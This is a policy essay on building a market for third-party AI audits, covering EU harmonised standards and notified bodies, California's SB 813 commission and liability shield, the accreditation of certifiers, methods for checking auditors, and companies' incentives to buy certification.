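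### Europe's late standards

The European Union's *harmonised standards* come closest to what a market of AI auditors would need, because they are meant to turn legal duties into things an inspector can check. The European Commission requests a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI drafts it. The Commission then reviews the draft against a checklist, including that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that another tester should be able to reproduce the tests.

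If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, but not before, a company that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the authorities presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use its own method instead, but must then show that the method meets those requirements.

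A harmonised standard can also reduce the demand for auditors. The AI Act lets makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, check their own compliance. Makers of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, must use an outside body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications.

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

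The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly so that companies would have the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes a plan to start the rules 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on fixed final dates if those came sooner. Lawmakers kept the final dates but dropped the link to standards. Leaseurope, a trade association, reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

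According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council of the EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

Linking the law's start date to the standards would have given the people drafting them, some of whom work for companies the Act regulates, some control over when it began. Fixed dates remove that control, but the rules could now take effect before the standards are ready. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest. That standard covers the provider's organisation, so an auditor would need other standards to judge how accurate or robust a system is.

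As of October, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives Brussels more time. Raposo objects to the Act's heavy demands on high-risk systems, which the delay does not reduce. The delay does not produce standards either. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the private bodies fail, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. A government that leaves drafting to private bodies needs a fallback of this kind and enough technical staff to make it credible.

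### California's abandoned commission

The successive versions of SB 813 that CalMatters reproduces differ on who should write the standards. At first, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have set their own requirements for the models they certified. Later, a state commission would have written the standards. In the final law, a state agency identifies standards that others have written.

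The mid-2026 draft gave the commission seven members. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they would have been one person from a larger AI business, one from a smaller AI business, an academic expert in AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The governor would have chosen five of them. Encode, an advocacy group, objected to giving one office so much power, and McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. He also agreed to give the accountancy board president's seat to a practising accountant.

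This commission would have written two tiers of standards. A *minimum compliance standard* would have tested whether a system met California law. An *advanced safety standard* would have tested whether it substantially exceeded the law, followed emerging best practice and achieved demonstrable results. As an invented example, the minimum standard for the hiring tool might have been the 80 percent rule, and the advanced standard might have required 95 percent on live applications and a fresh test every month. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced tier, and outside experts could have proposed advanced standards to the commission.

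The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. It argued that no seven people could judge technical standards for medicine, finance, transport, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment and allows judicial review. It feared that standards the state called voluntary would become binding in practice without those safeguards. TechNet, a technology trade group, shared BSA's worry about fragmentation and pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut.

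Supporters answered that a standing body could keep up with the technology better than a statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that technical requirements written into law might be obsolete before they took effect. It also said the advanced tier would give careful developers a credible way to prove that they are careful. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised the bill for dividing the work much as Hadfield and Clark propose.

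The commission's seven members would not have had to write every standard themselves, because the draft required the commission to evaluate existing standards and convene working groups. That weakens the objection about expertise, as does the example of California's workplace safety board, which also has seven members and covers industries from farming to construction. But that board inherited decades of evidence about falls and machinery. An AI commission would have lacked comparable evidence and needed a large staff to compensate. The committee's analysts suggested adding staff or having working groups draft each standard.

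The Chamber had the better case on procedure. Like the final law, the amended draft let a company cite its audit in a lawsuit, so the commission's standards would have had legal weight even if nobody had to follow them. The analysts proposed making the standards subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which would have resolved the Chamber's objection but slowed updates.

The Legislature removed the commission and both tiers instead. The law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires the Government Operations Agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Workers and civil society had reserved seats on the commission, but the agency now consults them, among other groups, "as appropriate". In practice, established standards bodies and the IVOs will do much of the writing, since IVOs propose their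 own benchmarks and methods when they apply.

That outcome only partly addresses one of the industry's complaints. In a letter about the companion bill, AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and lacking comprehensive standards. California now has a process for choosing among standards, but no public body responsible for writing the missing ones.

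### Can the largest companies dominate the committees?

Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can afford to send engineers to all of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few big companies dominated the drafting of Europe's AI standards. It wanted the public to know who employed the experts, which clients the consultants represented and what happened at meetings.

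The European Commission replied that writing the standards needs industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This evidence is weak because the Commission has no official statistics, the membership list does not give the experts' employers, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients.

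A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. In a hypothetical committee of 100 experts, 45 work for companies and spend 20 hours a week on the standard, while the other 55 can spare two hours each. The company employees are a minority of the members but supply 900 of the 1,010 weekly hours, or 89 percent.

To provide some counterweight, the EU gives about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. This money covers their work on standards of every kind, not only AI. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group seems mostly to observe. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with how long the process takes and how much it costs.

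The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests it is willing to. After it cites one, the European Parliament or a member state can object. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing the experts' affiliations would cost little. Paying outside experts to attend as often as company engineers would cost more, but it would deal with the imbalance in hours.

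Standard setters with independent funding still face some pressure. In the early 1990s the American accounting board proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have cut reported profits. Companies lobbied Congress, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop the plan. The board settled for requiring disclosure, and did not make companies count the options as an expense until 2004, after Enron. Having a government agency write the standards would not have solved the problem, because it would have faced the same lobbying.

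### How much power can government hand to a private body?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. When a private body takes part, courts also ask whether it is subordinate to a public agency that makes the final decision.

Two cases about coal illustrate how far the government can let private companies set rules for their industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger part of the industry set wages and hours for everyone else. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

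The Supreme Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects the money from telecommunications companies, and a private non-profit company estimates each quarter how much the fund will need. The FCC uses the estimate to set the rate, and the estimate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An appeals court had ruled that the combination of Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The majority found that Congress had set the policy and its limits, that the company only gave advice, and that the FCC remained free to change the estimate. It held that both delegations were lawful and that combining them did not make them unlawful.

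Horse racing is a closer parallel to AI standards. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules, which the Federal Trade Commission had to approve if they were consistent with the law. An appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022 because the commission could not override the authority's policy choices. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules. In 2023 and 2024 appeals courts upheld the revised rule-writing arrangement but disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers.

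Under this test, a private board could draft compulsory AI standards as long as a federal agency could reject or rewrite them. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be more open to legal challenge, because they could write detailed requirements and collect fines. Congress would probably have to let companies appeal to a public agency with full power to reverse the regulators' decisions. Ball's plan denies its commission broad power to make rules. That would be a serious weakness if certification were compulsory, but he makes it voluntary. California's final law avoids most of the difficulty the same way, although states have their own versions of the doctrine.

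The legal test concerns the agency's authority and has little to do with its competence. The FCC can check a private company's budget with ordinary accountants. But an AI agency could have full power to rewrite a standard for biological-weapons tests and still approve whatever the drafters sent it if nobody on its staff could tell whether the tests worked.

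## Who would license the auditors and check their work?

An agency that cannot tell whether a safety test works will struggle to tell whether an auditor is good. In many industries, governments leave much of that judgement to accreditation bodies, which examine the certifying firms. Several of these bodies now cover AI. They can detect when a certifier has unqualified staff or a conflict of interest, but they are less able to detect when it reaches wrong conclusions.

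### The accreditation chain

BSI, a British firm, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. By March 2026, the national accreditation bodies of Britain (UKAS), the Netherlands (RvA) and the United States (ANAB) had accredited it for this work, according to BSI (2026).

At the top, accreditation bodies check one another. Assessors from other countries visit UKAS and judge whether it is impartial and competent. Bodies that pass recognise each other's accreditations, so a foreign customer can rely on a certificate from a firm that UKAS has accredited. The main agreement is the International Accreditation Forum's Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, according to *Accreditation bodies for ISO 42001*, a guide by the software vendor Sprinto.

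UKAS examines BSI's staff, procedures and finances, reads some of its files and watches some of its auditors at work. BSI examines the client company, first by reviewing its documents and then by interviewing staff and checking records. The company tests its own AI systems.

Each body in the chain therefore mostly checks the procedures of the one below it. If the maker of a hiring tool runs a poor bias test, BSI's auditor may notice. UKAS would notice only if it happened to pick that client's file, and the foreign assessors almost certainly never would. Such a chain can miss a bad product for years, as when a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a certifier approved its quality system.

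The accreditation bodies have also had to learn about AI as they went along. *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), from the British testing trade association BMTA, reported that by July 2024 six certifiers had applied to join UKAS's pilot scheme while UKAS was still deciding what its own assessors needed to know. BSI was the first certifier UKAS accredited, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* reports that 15 certifiers have applied.

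Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, so here too the examined party pays its examiner. EU law limits accreditation bodies' temptation to be lenient by allowing each country only one, which may not make a profit or compete with other countries' bodies. In the United States, accreditation bodies compete for certifiers.

### What a certifier of AI management has to show

Certifiers need a standard to meet, as companies do. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for AI to the general rules for firms that certify management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body gives to applicants, sets out the general rules and ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause.

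An auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete at least 24 hours of training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The audit team as a whole must know the client's field and the kind of AI it uses, and must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

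Team leaders must normally have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001 under an experienced auditor. The standard that sets this rule was published in 2025, when few people had this experience, so it lets candidates substitute three information-security audits until the end of 2027. Until then, someone could lead an AI audit after training mainly on audits of passwords, backups and access controls.

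The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It may not outsource the audit to another firm, but it can hire individual auditors on contract. Someone other than the auditor must decide whether to certify.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot do the audit without that material, it cannot start until the client grants access. But the certifier itself decides whether the material is necessary, and it loses a fee if it refuses to start.

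The general rules make an auditor's visit easy to prepare for. The two sides agree on the dates in advance, and the client learns the auditors' names early enough to object to any of them for a valid reason. After the first audit, the certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit in the third year. But it can also visit unannounced to investigate complaints, and it must suspend the certificate of a client that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

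A careful certifier of office software could meet all of these requirements, and that may be enough for auditing a hiring tool. But a year's work with AI systems is little evidence that someone could judge a developer's tests for biological weapons risks, and ISO/IEC 42006 was not written for that job. The standard also requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of any product.

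### Europe's notified bodies

For some products, the EU goes beyond accreditation. National governments designate private or public organisations, called *notified bodies*, to check products before sale, as they already do for many medical devices. A notified body can refuse the certificate that a manufacturer needs.

Under the AI Act, a body that wants this role applies to the *notifying authority* in its country. The authority, or the national accreditation body on its behalf, checks the applicant's competence, independence, security and insurance. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work anywhere in the EU.

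The notifying authority continues to monitor the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission investigates when it has reason to doubt a body's competence, and it can itself withdraw the designation if the national government does not act. The Commission's oversight matters because a country may be reluctant to discipline a domestic firm that brings in business from across the EU.

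Most high-risk AI will never go to a notified body. Makers of exam-grading software and credit-scoring systems, like makers of hiring tools, can assess their own products. Certain biometric systems are an exception, though a public authority does any outside check on those intended for police or immigration authorities. AI inside a medical device goes to a notified body if the device itself has to. The Act does not require a notified body for general-purpose models, so Europe has no equivalent of the annual audit that Illinois will require of frontier developers.

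EU member states have been slow to designate their authorities. They had to do so by 2 August 2025, but Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some still had not a week before the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, gives the late arrival of national conformity-assessment arrangements as one reason compliance had been harder than expected.

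In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation body accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess biometric AI. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, calls DEKRA the first body accredited under the *EU AI Act*. Accreditation helps an applicant win designation but does not replace it, so probably no body had yet been designated for biometric AI. The Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the work each may do, so buyers can at least check whether a certificate comes from a body authorized to issue it.

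### Licensing a person, a firm or a method

ISO/IEC 42006 and the EU system both approve organisations. A government could also license individual auditors, as it licenses doctors, or approve testing methods.

Whether individuals or firms hold the licence affects which failures the licensing body can punish. Suppose an auditor passes the hiring tool after testing an old version, because her manager told her not to upset the client. If she holds a personal licence, she has a reason to refuse, because she could receive a ban that would still apply at her next employer. But licensing her doesn't give the body any power over the manager, or over a bonus scheme that rewards staff for keeping clients. If it licenses the firm, it can act on both. It can also require the firm to carry insurance and follow rules on conflicts of interest, although the people responsible for a bad audit may leave and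 set up another firm.

Neither licence helps if honest and well-trained auditors use a test that does not work. Hadfield and Clark would have government evaluate private regulators' services against the required outcome before licensing them. An applicant to regulate hiring tools, for example, would have to show that its methods reduce discrimination. California's designation criteria and the draft federal licence both include a review of methods. For hiring tools, the integrity of people and firms matters more than the method, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The method matters most for frontier models, where it is also the hardest thing to license because a test that works on this year's models may not work on next year's.

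The United Kingdom has begun with the people who do the checking. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan for outside checks on AI, which the British call *AI assurance*. The department proposed to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills the work requires, as steps towards certifying or registering professionals. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The plan does not require anyone to hire these professionals.

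Parts of a system for certifying individuals already exist. In 2026, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission revised their standard for organisations that certify people, and UKAS's *Technical bulletins* include instructions for moving to the new version. In the United States, TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, says ANAB has accredited its certificate for lead auditors of AI management systems.

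People in the trade agree on only part of what such a certificate should cover. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, standards and training for *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should grant accreditation. Some welcomed standards because they make the work more consistent, while others found that standards narrowed what they could examine. The interviewees also warned that certification might not make practice uniform enough to improve it.

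Groves and colleagues recommend separate certificates for different fields, because auditing AI in finance requires different knowledge from auditing it in social media. They also want the industry to develop strong professional norms. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of these views are, but the disagreement over who should accredit auditors is a practical problem, because a certificate is of little use if buyers do not know whose to trust.

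The same study defines "third party" more strictly than most laws do. It reserves the term for a reviewer who has no contract with the company and calls an auditor who has one a "second party", while ISO counts a hired certifier as a third party. By the study's definition, the "third-party" audits in the American laws and bills would be second-party audits.

### Checking auditors after they have a licence

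Qualifications show only what auditors could do when they applied. A licensing body can check their later work by inspecting their files, repeating their audits, giving them systems with known flaws to audit, or tracking what happens to the companies they pass.

*Inspecting files* is the cheapest and most common method. The inspector picks some finished audits and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This exposes skipped tests, missing records and undeclared conflicts of interest. It will not reveal that the client selected the data behind a tidy file, or that a properly recorded test was useless. The inspector needs to know more about auditing than about AI, but must have access to the auditor's papers, which contain clients' secrets.

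File reviews can be brief. When a similar standard for information-security certifiers changed, UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* estimated 1.25 days to review each certifier's changes and complete the paperwork, with an office visit only if doubts remained after the document review. Assessors can learn more by watching an audit, but auditors who know they are being watched are likely to take more care than usual.

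*Repeating an audit* tests the conclusion itself. A second team examines the same system, ideally without knowing the first team's result. This can catch both incompetence and leniency, and trials in other industries have tested a form of it called a backcheck. A repeat audit costs almost as much as the original. The client has to give access twice and keep a copy of the version that the first team tested, and the licensing body needs people at least as skilled as the auditors.

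A second result can also differ by chance. Suppose the hiring tool recommends about 40 percent of men. The first auditor reports that it recommends women at 82 percent of the men's rate, which passes the 80 percent rule, and the second team finds 75 percent. If each team used a separate random sample of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. With samples of 100 men and 100 women, it would occur about three times in four, so the licensing body would have no grounds for acting against the auditor.

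The licensing body must repeat a larger share of audits when each auditor has fewer clients. By the earlier calculation, the chance of losing the licence has to exceed 2 percent for an auditor with 50 clients and 33 percent for one with three. If a repeat audit exposes half of all hidden failures and an exposed auditor always loses its licence, the licensing body must repeat more than 4 percent of the first auditor's work and more than two thirds of the second's. The market for frontier AI audits is small, so repeating enough of them comes close to having a public agency do the audits itself.

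*Planting known flaws* in AI systems measures how often an auditor finds them. The licensing body could alter a hiring tool so that it marks down applicants with gaps in employment, or train a small model to hide a dangerous skill, and ask each auditor to examine it. American medical laboratories already face tests like this several times a year, when an outside programme sends them samples with known contents to analyse. The method doesn't require access to real clients' secrets, but building realistic flaws that auditors have not seen before takes a great deal of skill.

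Testing auditors with a few planted flaws is unreliable. If a licensing body plants five independent flaws and requires an auditor to find them all, an auditor who finds 90 percent of such flaws will pass only 59 percent of the time, and one who finds 70 percent will still pass 17 percent of the time. The test also measures ability more than honesty, because no fee depends on what the auditor finds. To test honesty, a real client would have to submit the flawed system as if it wanted a certificate, without telling the auditor it was a test.

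*Tracking later incidents* needs the least access. The licensing body records which auditor passed each system and compares auditors by the incidents that later occur in those systems. This can reveal failures that every other method misses, including faults in the standard itself. It requires companies to report incidents honestly, and the body has to allow for some auditors taking on riskier clients.

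Judging auditors by their clients' incidents is slow, and it works only after harm has occurred. Suppose that each client of a careful auditor has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident in a year, and each client of a lax one has a 2 percent chance. With 50 clients, the lax auditor still has a 36 percent chance of a year with no incidents. An auditor's record on catastrophes could stay clean until the catastrophe its audits were supposed to prevent.

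The existing rules for AI certifiers rely on the gentler methods. Under NABCB's checklist, certifiers monitor their own auditors through on-site evaluation, review of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. The checklist does not mention planted flaws or repeat audits. Clients may report that an auditor was rude or disorganised, but they have little reason to complain that an audit was too easy. A licensing body that wanted to catch lenient auditors would do best to inspect files widely and use its scarce experts for a few secret tests and repeat audits.

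### Strict or easy entry

These checks have little force unless the licensing body is willing to suspend an auditor. Suspension stops further bad audits, but it leaves clients without an auditor and casts doubt on the certificates they already hold. Other firms therefore need enough spare capacity to take over the work, and the licensing body needs enough expertise to decide which old certificates are still valid.

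Strict entry rules make that capacity scarce. Many people who understand how frontier models fail are current or recent employees of the companies that build them, so a long ban on former employees would exclude some of the best candidates. Loose rules would admit more audit firms, including weak ones, and AI companies could then look for the weakest.

In a very small market, adding audit firms creates another problem. If two auditors evenly split the six companies that signed the White House accord, suspending one removes half the auditing capacity. If six auditors have one client each, suspending one causes little disruption, but the threat of suspension no longer works, because an auditor that reports a failure is certain to lose its only client, while one that hides the failure loses that client only if someone finds out.

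A fine can deter an auditor that has few clients to lose. If an auditor has *n* clients and would also pay a fine worth *f* fees, honesty pays when the chance of being caught is greater than 1/(*n* + *f*). For an auditor with one client, a fine of nine fees lowers that threshold from 100 percent to 10 percent. Damages in court could have the same effect, but the draft federal law would shield auditors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Heavy fines also discourage small firms from entering the market.

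One licence could also cover both frontier models and ordinary AI. An auditor with three frontier clients and 40 makers of business software would then risk losing all 43 clients' fees if it hid one failure. Separate qualifications within that licence, like the tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend, would stop a specialist in hiring tools from auditing models for biological weapons risks. This arrangement favours large firms with many kinds of client, such as the big accounting networks. In *AI assessments*, ACCA, an accountants' association, and EY, one of those networks, ask policymakers to help build the market's capacity to provide good assessments, which could benefit them both.

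Temporary licences could let auditing begin before enough experts exist. ISO/IEC 42006 similarly lets information-security auditors lead teams for a limited time. A licensing body could admit new firms for two years, repeat a large share of their first audits, and renew only firms whose results the repeat audits confirmed. It would also need a small public team skilled enough to take over the audits of any firm it suspends.

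## Why would a company buy an audit?

An audit costs money, takes engineers' time, and may document a problem that the company would rather keep off the record. A company might still buy one because the law requires it, customers or investors ask for it, or it gives some protection against lawsuits. These reasons do not all favour the same kind of audit.

### Sources of demand

A legal duty like the one in Illinois covers careless companies as well as careful ones, which no voluntary scheme can guarantee. But a company that buys an audit only because it has to will look for the cheapest one the law accepts, so the quality depends on how strictly the law defines an audit. Such duties are also hard to enact. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several bills, on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots, whose early versions required independent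 audits. One of them, SB 53, became the state's frontier AI law in 2025, but without the yearly compliance audit required in an earlier draft.

Customers can create demand for audits without a new law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that bill's first version, suggested that companies might seek certification just to win the trust of business customers, consumers and government purchasing officers. An employer choosing a hiring tool would want to know how it treats applicants like its own, so the tool's maker has a reason to buy a thorough test of the product. Consumers who see a badge on a chatbot's home page usually can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one, which gives the chatbot's maker more reason to choose a badge that people recognise.

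Governments buy a lot of software and can write the purchasing rules themselves. Connecticut's SB 5, as the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described it in April, would bar state agencies from acquiring AI unless its use met state standards. The agency would also have to assess the system's impact and publish the assessment at least 60 days before using it. An audit of the product's effects on people would help with that assessment much more than a certificate for the vendor's management system would. But strict purchasing rules can delay a government's own projects. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped California agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had a standard for them, saying that parts of it would cause delays and raise costs.

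Investors mostly want to know what could cost the company money. Before they buy a stake, a detailed confidential audit is worth more to them than a public certificate, though they may prefer reassuring publicity once they own shares. In a letter to California legislators about AB 1405, four trade groups asked for standards that would let shareholders and courts rely on audit reports. That suggests companies see a use for such reports, but it is weak evidence that investors are ready to pay for them.

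Protection from lawsuits can give a company a reason to buy either a strict audit or an easy one. The company needs an audit that will hold up under cross-examination if a judge looks at how good it was, but an easy audit is enough if every valid certificate gives the same protection.

### California's liability shield

The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, took the second approach. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers of AI models and applications. California law normally makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Under the bill, if a system was certified at the time of an injury, the defendant would have had a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

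The bill offered broader protection than Ball's plan, which protects developers when customers misuse their models. The bill also covered a developer's own negligence and protected businesses that deployed a certified system.

Supporters saw the shield as a fair exchange for taking more care than the law required. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that people would adopt AI more widely if they trusted it and the law was clear. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed a predictable system that did not rely on heavy regulation, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge compliance. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball more broadly criticized modern American tort law for letting judges and juries routinely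 find fault with products that expert regulators had deemed safe.

The committee's analysts were unconvinced. They imagined a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. A car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, and the only penalty would be the certifier's possible loss of its designation. The liability shield would also have given the company a reason not to look for problems, because ignorance would make intentional misconduct harder to prove.

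They also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the bill gave the state few ways to stop them. The attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. A company with a rigorous certificate could use it to show that it had been careful, and if the certifier's standards were poor, the victim should be free to say so. Three other groups asked the legislature to drop the shield and require developers to submit to regulation. They argued that if an armed AI drone accidentally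 shot down an airliner, the developer would be immune even if the attorney general had already begun to revoke its certifier's designation.

The attorneys' argument does not fully answer Ball, since a company with an excellent audit could still lose before an unsympathetic jury. But the result in the fleet example is hard to defend, because the shield would have protected a company that knew about a danger its certifier had missed.

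The protection shrank in stages. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a *rebuttable presumption*. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until the other side produced evidence to the contrary. Businesses that only deployed the system lost their protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this version in May, shortly before the bill stalled. By January 2026 the list of provisions from California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) no longer included a presumption. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered legal protection, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

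In July an Assembly committee added the rule that became law, which makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts already do, this rule changes very little. Under the law's text on GovBuddy, failing to meet one of the agency's standards also does not by itself make a company liable. A company that skips the audit therefore takes on little extra legal risk.

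Ohio is considering a stronger liability shield. HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a presumption that the owner of a verified system is not liable. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the presumption would apply only if the injury came from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify and had verified. To overcome it, the victim would have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the injury and was of a kind listed in the bill. The list includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring corrections the IVO had ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

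Ohio's version, *House Bill 628* (2026), would deal with the self-driving fleet better than California's first bill, because a company that found a serious new danger and kept it from the IVO could lose its protection. The bill had committee hearings in March 2026.

Connecticut chose a rule closer to California's final one. In its pilot programme, a company may show a court its verification when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, but not when the state brings an enforcement case. A company that was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored its corrections cannot use the evidence at all. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explained in May that a second bill replaced these provisions with similar ones that run from October 2027 to March 2031. CBIA, the state's business association, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that without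 a true safe harbour, verification might not be worth the cost to companies.

### What the protection is worth

An invented example shows why CBIA might be right. An AI company expects to pay $40 million a year in claims. An audit and the repairs the auditor demands cost $8 million a year. For now, the example ignores any claims that the repairs would prevent.

A shield that halves the claims is worth $20 million, so the company buys the audit and comes out $12 million ahead. A rule like California's might help it win or settle a few more cases. If that cuts claims by 10 percent, the rule is worth only $4 million, and the company does not buy the audit. The break-even reduction in claims is the cost of the audit and repairs divided by the expected claims, which here is $8 million divided by $40 million, or 20 percent.

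By the same calculation, a company that expects only $6 million a year in claims would not pay $8 million even for complete immunity. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects HB 628 to affect very few lawsuits, at least in the near term, because the technology is so new. If so, few companies might buy audits at first, even with Ohio's strong presumption.

A liability shield is a particularly poor reward for preventing catastrophes. If a company with $2 billion in assets causes $100 billion of harm, it can pay only about $2 billion. Immunity from the other $98 billion is therefore worth nothing to its owners, though compulsory insurance could change that.

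A stronger liability shield leads more companies to buy audits, but it also makes a certificate that is easy to get more valuable. Suppose a second, lenient certifier charges the company $1 million and requires no repairs, and the law halves claims against anyone with either certificate. The company would now gain $12 million a year from using the strict certifier and $19 million from using the lenient one.

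Repairs prevent some claims, which favours the strict certifier. Without a shield, the extra $7 million would pay for itself if it prevented 17.5 percent of the claims. With the shield, the company pays only half of each claim, so the same spending has to prevent 35 percent. The shield therefore makes safety work a worse investment, even as it makes a certificate more valuable.

Ball proposes that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the government revokes its licence. In this example, if the company ignores the claims that repairs would prevent, the strict certifier becomes the better choice only when the chance of losing the protection exceeds 35 percent a year. The chance would be far lower than that if the regulator rarely caught lenient certifiers.

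### When a certificate attracts the wrong companies

A voluntary certificate separates careful companies from careless ones when only the careful ones find it worth the cost. Suppose a careful company expects $20 million a year in claims and a careless one expects $60 million. If the certificate came with a liability shield that halved claims, it would save the first company $10 million and the second $30 million. If earning it would cost the careful company $5 million but require the careless one to spend $35 million on repairs, only the careful company would buy it, and customers could trust the certificate.

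Now suppose the certifier demands no repairs and charges everyone $3 million. Both companies buy, so customers can't use the certificate to tell them apart. If a weaker rule cuts claims by only 10 percent, the protection is worth $2 million to the careful company and $6 million to the careless one, so only the careless company pays the $3 million. Economists call this *adverse selection*. It also happens in insurance, when the people most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy a policy.

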